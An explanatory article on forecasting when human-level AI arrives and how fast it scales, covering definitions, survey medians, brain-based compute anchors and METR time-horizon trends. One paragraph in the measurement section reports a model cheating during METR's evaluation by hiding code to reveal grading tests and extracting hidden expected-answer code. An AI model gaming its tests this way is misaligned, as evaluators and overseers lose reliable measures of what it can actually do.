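# How soon human-level AI could be built, and how fast it could be scaled up afterwards

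## Human-level AI and the two questions about its speed

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they can. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and some call it strong AI. One question is when somebody will build it. The other is how quickly its owners could then go from one system to thousands or millions, and how quickly they could add the hardware to run more.

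Human-level AI could arrive late and still scale up quickly, or arrive early and scale up slowly. If the first one arrives in 2050 but runs on a single chip, and companies by then own hundreds of millions of those chips, its owners could load the same software onto every chip they can rent. The world would go from no such workers to millions of them overnight. If the first one instead arrives next year and needs a whole data centre to run, a company with three data centres would have only three artificial workers, and would have to build another data centre to add a fourth. The late case is an example of a compute overhang, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does.

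In AI forecasting, a timeline is a prediction of when a stated milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, and the shorter the period, the faster the takeoff. Takeoff refers to gains in the systems' ability, not their number. Running a million copies of an AI with a middling engineer's skill doesn't make any of them more skilled, though the copies may bring better systems closer if they all work on AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, covers dates and takeoff in one calculation. It runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

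### Training, inference and copies

The overnight case depends on how developers make these systems. They start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They run enormous amounts of text and other data through it in batches, adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve the network's output. This process, called training, produces a file. Running that file to do work is called inference. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and each token requires some arithmetic.

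The unit for that arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A number of FLOP is an amount of work; FLOP per second is the speed of a piece of hardware. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, and inference about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model handles. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Its training compute, the total number of operations that went into producing it, is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need nearly 300 years for this, and ten thousand such chips in perfect step would need ten days. A single token from the finished model costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which the same chip could get through in a fifth of a millisecond. (Real chips are slower, partly because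 they spend time waiting for data from memory.)

At two bytes per parameter, the file for this model takes up 200 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it in minutes for almost no money. The remaining expense is chip time for each copy, meaning one running instance of the model working on its own task. The developer pays for training once, however many copies run afterwards. A second surgeon, by contrast, needs her own twenty-odd years of school and hospital training, because nobody can load the first surgeon's skill into her.

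### What counts as human-level

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to name two views about computers and the mind. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, while strong AI is the view that an appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). Searle rejected strong AI because he held that brains cause minds, and that syntax (the handling of symbols by rule) does not suffice for semantics (what the symbols mean). He wrote that a machine could think, but only if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's, and that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking" (text hosted by the MIT Open Learning Library).

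Searle's argument does not affect how soon human-level AI could be built or how fast it could be scaled up. Even if he is right, a program could still draft contracts and repair software as well as a professional without understanding any of it, and its owners could copy it just as fast. Futurists later adopted the phrase "strong AI" for that ability, whether or not the program has a mind. Human-level AI is strong AI in this later sense.

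Forecasters also define human-level ability in very different ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers for the research group AI Impacts, used two definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a third, with a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concentrates on a narrower milestone, the automated coder. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has his own broad definition, reported by the Free Press Journal (2026).

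| Milestone | Source | What the AI must do | Physical work | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Accomplish every task better than human workers, unaided | Included, as worded | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Grace and colleagues | Do the same for every occupation | Included | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
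| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | Be so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Excluded | None stated, though the company's choice depends on it |
| AGI | Hassabis, in the Free Press Journal | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | Not stated | None |

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents put a 50% chance of full automation of labor more than sixty years later than a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The two dates should be nearly the same, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions also concern feasibility rather than adoption, and exclude cases such as jury service, where being human is essential. In the newest round, which AI Impacts held in December 2024 and published in September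 2026, the gap is still 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The dates for a 10% chance are much closer, and were only ten years apart in the 2023 survey.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have read "occupation" as including physical work and "task" as excluding it. Others may have estimated when workers would actually be replaced, despite the instruction not to. Whatever the cause, random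 subsets of one pool of researchers gave dates more than a working lifetime apart for events that were defined in almost the same way. A difference of five or ten years between two forecasts with different definitions is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters disagree about AI.

The cost of running a system affects both questions about speed. The early system that fills a data centre could meet Hassabis's definition on the day it first works. It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test until its running cost fell to five times that of the equivalent human labour, and the AI Impacts test until it became cheaper than a worker. Predicting a date under either of the last two definitions therefore partly means predicting when inference will become cheap. By the time a system meets either one, the number of available chips, rather than the price of running each copy, limits how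 many copies can run.

Definitions of human-level AI also differ in whom the AI has to match. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) also used the name high-level machine intelligence, but for machines that perform "at least as well as a typical human", so survey results under that name do not all concern the same event. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about systems that handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside their original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. In this small poll, 22.3% answered that such AI already exists, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. At the other extreme, Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" that hardly any human professional could pass. A system would be trained only on knowledge available up to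 1911, then tested on whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, is both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, so it could exclude a system that can do most remote jobs. But it leaves out long projects and new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

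The automated coder covers a single occupation, and the test is an employer's preference instead of a list of tasks. It could arrive well before the broader milestones and still greatly affect takeoff, because programmers build AI. The AI Futures Project also defines more advanced milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place the superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A higher milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The newsletter thezvi counts both as forms of superintelligence, but the AI Futures Project reserves that word for something stronger, so the length of a takeoff also depends on which milestones an author chooses as its start and end.

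### How to read a median forecast

A forecaster who names one year usually has a range of years in mind. A probability distribution gives each year a share of the probability, and the median is the year in which the running total reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving next year, 20% the year after, 15% in the third year and 10% in the fourth, and spreads the remaining 45% evenly over the thirty years after that. This forecast can be fairly summarized by its most likely year (the mode), which is the second, by its median, which is the fourth, or by its average, which is about the tenth.

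AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape, with a long tail towards later years. One reason, according to the AI Futures Project, is that computing power and research staff are expected to grow more slowly in later years, so a milestone that isn't reached early may take much longer. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was built around a date close to its authors' modes and earlier than their medians. When the group later released new medians, several newspapers compared them with the old mode and overstated the delay. The group responded with a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

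Survey medians also depend on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve may not match anyone's view. If half the respondents are sure of arrival within five years and the other half are sure of arrival in the fiftieth year, the averaged curve stays at 50% for forty-five years, and a few respondents changing their minds could move the median from one end of that period to the other. The form of the question matters too. Half the respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, while the other half were given probabilities and asked for years. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate,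 and the published figure weights them equally.

A single median also omits the forecaster's uncertainty. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave a date for a 50% chance and a date for a 90% chance, which were 25 to 35 years apart. People who build a forecasting model may not fully believe the probabilities it produces. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought his group's model was too confident about the automated coder, so he lowered its probability from 70% to 60% for one date and from nearly 90% to 80% for a date five years later. His colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used one model with different settings, and their medians for that milestone were two years apart in the spring of 2026.

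Many forecasts hold only on a condition, and the condition is easy to lose when somebody repeats the number. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' medians are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% for the same years, so even odds fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and not in 2050. (This is rough, since it multiplies the medians of separate answers.)

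A "no slowdown" condition works similarly. It excludes futures in which governments or companies hold AI back, and in most of those the milestone comes late. If a forecaster sees a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by some date without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to miss that date, the overall chance is 35%. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its future forecasts would assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Its members conceded that they had been unclear before, because their documentation implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of them had explicitly assumed none. Their older and newer dates are therefore not strictly comparable. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their latest forecast, and they call for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If a pause happens and the date passes without the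 milestone, that will not count against the forecast.

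## Dates derived from the brain and from the growth of computing

The oldest way to predict when human-level AI could be built is to work out when computers will be powerful enough for it. A forecaster estimates how much computation human-level AI requires, usually by comparison with the human brain, then how much is available now and how quickly that amount is growing. The forecast date is the year when the available computation reaches the required amount. This method doesn't require testing an AI system, so people could use it decades before there were systems worth testing.

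### The calculation

Suppose the largest training run today takes C operations, and the largest run grows by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes C × gᵗ. If human-level AI requires R operations, the time until the largest run reaches R is

t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run for which it has published an estimate used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Developers rarely disclose these figures, so newer models may well have used more. With C = 5 × 10²⁶ and g = 5, a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP would be met about 4.7 years after Grok 4's release, in early 2030, and a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP after about 13 years, in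 late 2038.

Each further factor of ten in R adds only 1.4 years, so an error of a factor of ten or a hundred changes the date little. But published requirements range from 10²⁴, which many models have already passed, to 10⁴¹, which would take another twenty years. As long as the present trend holds, the date depends much more on R than on g. Across Epoch's 90% interval for g, from 4 to 6, the 10³⁶ case is between 12 and 15 years away.

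The trend may not hold. The performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by only 49% a year since 2023, and companies supplied most of the remaining growth by spending more and training for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, according to Epoch AI. Companies may also prefer to use their chips for other work. An Epoch researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

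Better algorithms, by contrast, achieve the same ability with less computation. Forecasters allow for this by counting "effective compute", the physical amount of computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites an estimate that efficiency triples every year. The table gives the number of years from mid-2025 until the largest run reaches each requirement, for three growth rates.

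| Requirement (FLOP) | Chips get cheaper, nothing else changes (g = 1.49) | Present trend (g = 5) | Present trend plus better algorithms (g = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 19 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 10³³ | 36 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 10³⁶ | 54 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| 10⁴¹ | 83 | 20.5 | 12.2 |

### When a computer would match one brain

The early forecasters asked when a computer could perform as many operations per second as a brain. This comparison concerns the speed needed to run a finished mind and leaves out the total computation needed to train it.

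In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls first estimating that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could then do. But his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were sufficient and the field was short of theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly putting the shortage at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, the date of human-level AI can't be derived from the growth of hardware.

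Moravec later arrived at a figure a hundred times higher in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, a patch of nerve tissue whose function researchers understand well. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

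Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Later programs have shown that Deep Blue's near-parity with Kasparov was poor evidence about how much computation a brain performs. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), points out that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain is enough to play chess far better than people do.

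Moravec based his date on the assumption that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when hiring a person costs far less. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The hardware arrived roughly on time. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs close to 10¹⁴ operations per second. His economic assumption was less accurate, since companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on a single training run. They can do so because the trained model can be copied, as Moravec expected robot makers to do with their machines' "brains".

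The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge dated a more advanced milestone than human-level AI. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He relied on the steady growth of hardware, and allowed extra time for the many false starts he expected in software. Vinge also reported a dispute over R at a 1992 workshop. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believe, which would make hardware as much as ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap takes 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes 50.

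In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) turned this kind of disagreement into a range of estimates for the computing power needed to match the brain. For the upper estimate, which assumes that every neuron is simulated separately, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. For the lower estimate, he used Moravec's 10¹⁴, which assumes that programmers can replace groups of a thousand neurons with something that needs less computation. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

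Both predictions came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Human-level AI did not arrive with either machine. Bostrom had treated software as a separate problem, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods by about 2012. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

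The best-known dates come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he took 10¹⁶ calculations per second as the brain's capacity and predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He predicted the "singularity" for 2045, when the AI created in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, describes how he extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, back through transistors and vacuum tubes to mechanical calculators. He argued that a new technology had always taken over when the old one reached its limits, so the trend could continue after silicon chips.

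### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that faster hardware is no use without the right software, and that writing it requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. Such understanding doesn't grow exponentially, they said, because the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more elaborate their theories have to become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake, and they expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

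Kurzweil answered within days that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as they supposed. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million, and only part of that describes the brain, so most of the brain's detail must come from repeating a few patterns and from learning. Moravec had already made the same comparison, between 100 billion neurons and a genome of a few billion bits. Bostrom added evidence from newborn ferrets. When researchers surgically routed signals from the eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features.

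Events since 2011 support part of each argument. Allen and Greaves were right that brain-sized hardware would not produce human-level AI by itself. But the developers of language models never worked out how human cognition operates. They wrote fairly short training programs and let the networks learn the rest from data, which is much closer to Kurzweil's view. His genome argument still overlooks how long it can take to find a short set of instructions that works. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years, and a comparison of the speeds of computers and brains leaves that search out.

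### Biological anchors

Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful estimate of the computing power needed to run a system that matches the brain. One of its methods assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software. The top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom, and computing power would take about twenty years to grow that much at the 18-month doubling time that the futurists used.

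*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues for the low end, partly because simulating a machine's components takes far more computing power than doing the machine's job. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to reproduce a Super Nintendo exactly, though the console itself ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact imitations that could still play the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs. Similarly, a program that learns as the brain does might need far less computing power if it doesn't simulate neurons. The essay puts the reduction at a factor of perhaps 100, but acknowledges that it doesn't justify this number.

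Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, went from running costs to training costs in a long draft report of 2020, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI, in her sense, changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took several biological quantities as rival guesses, or anchors, for the training compute it would require with the algorithms of 2020:

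- **One human lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **A brain-sized neural network.** Developers train a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, on as much data as a network of that size needs. The cost depends on the "horizon", meaning how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra used three versions, with horizons from seconds to years.
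- **The genome.** The network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and also needs long horizons.
- **All of evolution.** The total for every nervous system since the first ones appeared is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Spread over a billion years, this is equivalent to about three billion human brains running continuously, though nearly all of it comes from tiny worms. (Alexander gives the total as 10⁴⁵, which at fivefold growth would add almost six years.)

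Cotra gave the three neural-network versions 20%, 30% and 15% of the probability, from the shortest horizon to the longest. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%, and left 10% for the possibility that the requirement exceeded all of them. She made clear that these weights were judgements. Combined with her forecasts for spending, chip prices and algorithms, they gave a median of about 2053. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think short-horizon training might go further than she had assumed, and partly because she had lowered her bar for transformative AI, since AI that automates research could be transformative without matching people at everything.

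### Why the median came out too late

The larger error in Cotra's model turned out to be its growth rate, though most of the early criticism concerned the anchors, particularly the worms. The model, and an extension of it that Tom Davidson published in 2023, assumed that effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. When John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data in 2025, he found a factor of 10.7. Both models were roughly right about spending and chip prices, but they assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

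Cotra had relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. She then assumed even slower progress, reasoning that researchers can directly improve performance on a narrow benchmark but not on a system nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

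According to Alexander, the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than the 22-year figure implies because she also expected growth to slow. Correcting the inputs moves the forecast of Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030. An error in R adds or removes a fixed number of years, while an error in g changes the whole wait proportionally, so it matters most when the requirement is far away.

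The model also understated the uncertainty in its forecast. It put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for treating important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single numbers. If Cotra had entered a range for that rate, the model would have given the early dates more probability.

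### Whether brains are a fair comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that you can't infer anything about one from a total for the other. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody infers from this how many watts a human-level AI will draw. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make any calculation based on current ones irrelevant. His view of R is extreme. He has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995.

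Brains and language models certainly differ greatly. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the ratio of the computation used to train a mind to the computation needed to run it is about ten million times lower for brains than the ratio extrapolated from language models. The paper's author has no good explanation for this.

One reply is to use the brain only as an upper bound on the size of model needed. Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) does this on the grounds that most tasks probably use a small fraction of what the brain can do. This is reasonable, but an upper bound gives a latest date rather than a median. Another reply is to leave the brain out, as Epoch AI did in a later model that kept Cotra's treatment of spending, chip prices and algorithms but derived the requirement from how language models improve with scale.

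Alexander replies that the predicted upheaval in methods hadn't happened by early 2026, and that AI had improved fairly smoothly with effective compute. He also credits Yudkowsky for a separate argument that 2050 was too late an estimate, because either the current methods would succeed early or researchers would have decades to find better ones. Yudkowsky's objection shows that no single anchor can be taken as a measurement of R, but it doesn't affect the estimates of supply, which can be useful without any anchor.

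### Which anchors are still possible

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the lifetime anchor. GPT-4 took about twenty times that anchor and Grok 4 about five hundred times. None of these models could replace professionals across most occupations, so 10²⁴ FLOP is too little with the methods their developers used. A better method may need no more than that, since every adult learned with about that much. If somebody finds one, there is already far more hardware than needed to train human-level AI.

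The higher anchors are closer than the raw figures suggest, because Cotra stated them for the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency tripled in each of the next five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. On the same trends, the largest training run would have reached the equivalent of 10³⁰ FLOP in the first half of 2026, which is around the level of her lower neural-network estimates.

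Alexander thinks the shortest of Cotra's horizons is already ruled out, because models can do tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being human-level. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the wait for feedback during training. Language models train mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback at every step, yet they have learned to do work that takes people hours. Developers have since added training on longer tasks, which makes the evidence harder to interpret, but if anything it favours short horizons.

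Only success with less computation can rule out a high anchor. Still, the evolution anchor looks implausible, because it implies that Grok 4 had about a trillionth of the effective compute needed for human-level AI, and systems that far short should not be as useful as they are. It may also be unaffordable. Dewey assumed budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion per run and two to five decades of falling prices, and got runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. These are at least ten million times smaller than the anchor requires, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

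The most plausible requirements therefore range from about 10³⁰ to perhaps 10³⁶ in Cotra's units. If effective compute keeps growing fifteenfold a year, the largest training run reaches the top of that range in about 2031. If growth falls back to the 3.6-fold a year that Cotra's model assumed, it reaches the top at the end of 2037.

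## Dates derived from trends in what AI can do

Forecasters can now test AI systems directly, so they no longer have to derive a date from comparisons with the brain. They measure what the best systems can do and how fast that is improving, then extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach a given level. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The AI itself may take only minutes on a task that takes a person several hours.

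### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects software tasks that range from a few seconds' work to many hours', and pays skilled people to attempt them. The average time of the successful attempts counts as the task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates a length. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, records which ones the model completes, and fits a logistic curve to the results, a method set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write the curve is

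p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. These two points imply that b is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, so a model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer than its horizon.

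METR repeats this for each leading model and plots the horizons against release dates. If the horizons grow exponentially, they form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
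| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) recalculated its results with a larger set of tasks. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, so the first four values aren't strictly comparable with the last two.

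The horizon doubled almost six times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about once every five months. METR's trend line through all models since 2019 doubles roughly every seven months, while its line through models released since 2024 doubles every 89 days. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the older set of tasks, so changing the tasks alone made the trend about a fifth faster. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

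### From hours to work-years

The number of doublings between a present horizon and a target is log₂(target/present). From 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours is about 3.4 doublings, and to a work-year of 2,000 hours about 7. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
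| 4 months | Late April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

The middle row is close to what the AI Futures Project assumed in spring 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland put it at 4.5. Based on that row, the best model of November 2026 should have a horizon of about 64 hours.

All six dates depend on the doubling time staying constant, but the growth in computing power and research staff that produced the trend could slow, or AI could speed up its own development. The dates are also calculated from a 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview, which is only a lower bound. If the true value was 32 hours, every date would move one doubling time earlier. A model with a work-year horizon would complete only half of a set of well-defined software tasks of that length, and an employer would need more than that to replace programmers.

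### How reliable the measurements are

The tasks behind METR's original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. If a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon is longer than eight hours, but the tasks can't show how much longer. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable for this reason. Even in the range that decided recent results, *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on for commercial reasons.

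METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That makes sense, because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the ratios between models stay the same. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR's times for long tasks are too short, and the true trend is faster than the measured one.

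*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that equal ratios of human time don't always represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. In its statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably came from this easier range. The growth since then has been in the harder range, which makes the recent pace more impressive.

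The dates also depend on the success rate required. GPT-5's 50% horizon was five and a half times its 80% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings. If that ratio holds for later models, requiring 80% success adds about ten months to the middle row of the table. Which rate matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. A programmer with good automatic tests can use an agent that fails half the time, but a company couldn't rely on that agent to run its payroll.

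Cheating made one time horizon measurement almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

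The horizons may also be too low, because METR originally gave most models only a basic scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run programs and manage its notes. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that better scaffolds could split a long project into shorter pieces and check each one. Lifland replied that METR had since compared its scaffold with commercial ones such as Claude Code, and that he considered the concern valid but small.

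### From trends to a date for the automated coder

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by simulating the growth of effective compute year by year, including the extra growth from AI helping to write software. It therefore needs a figure for how much effective compute an automated coder requires. This figure is like the R of the brain-based forecasts, but the model derives it from the performance of existing systems, which it can do in three ways.

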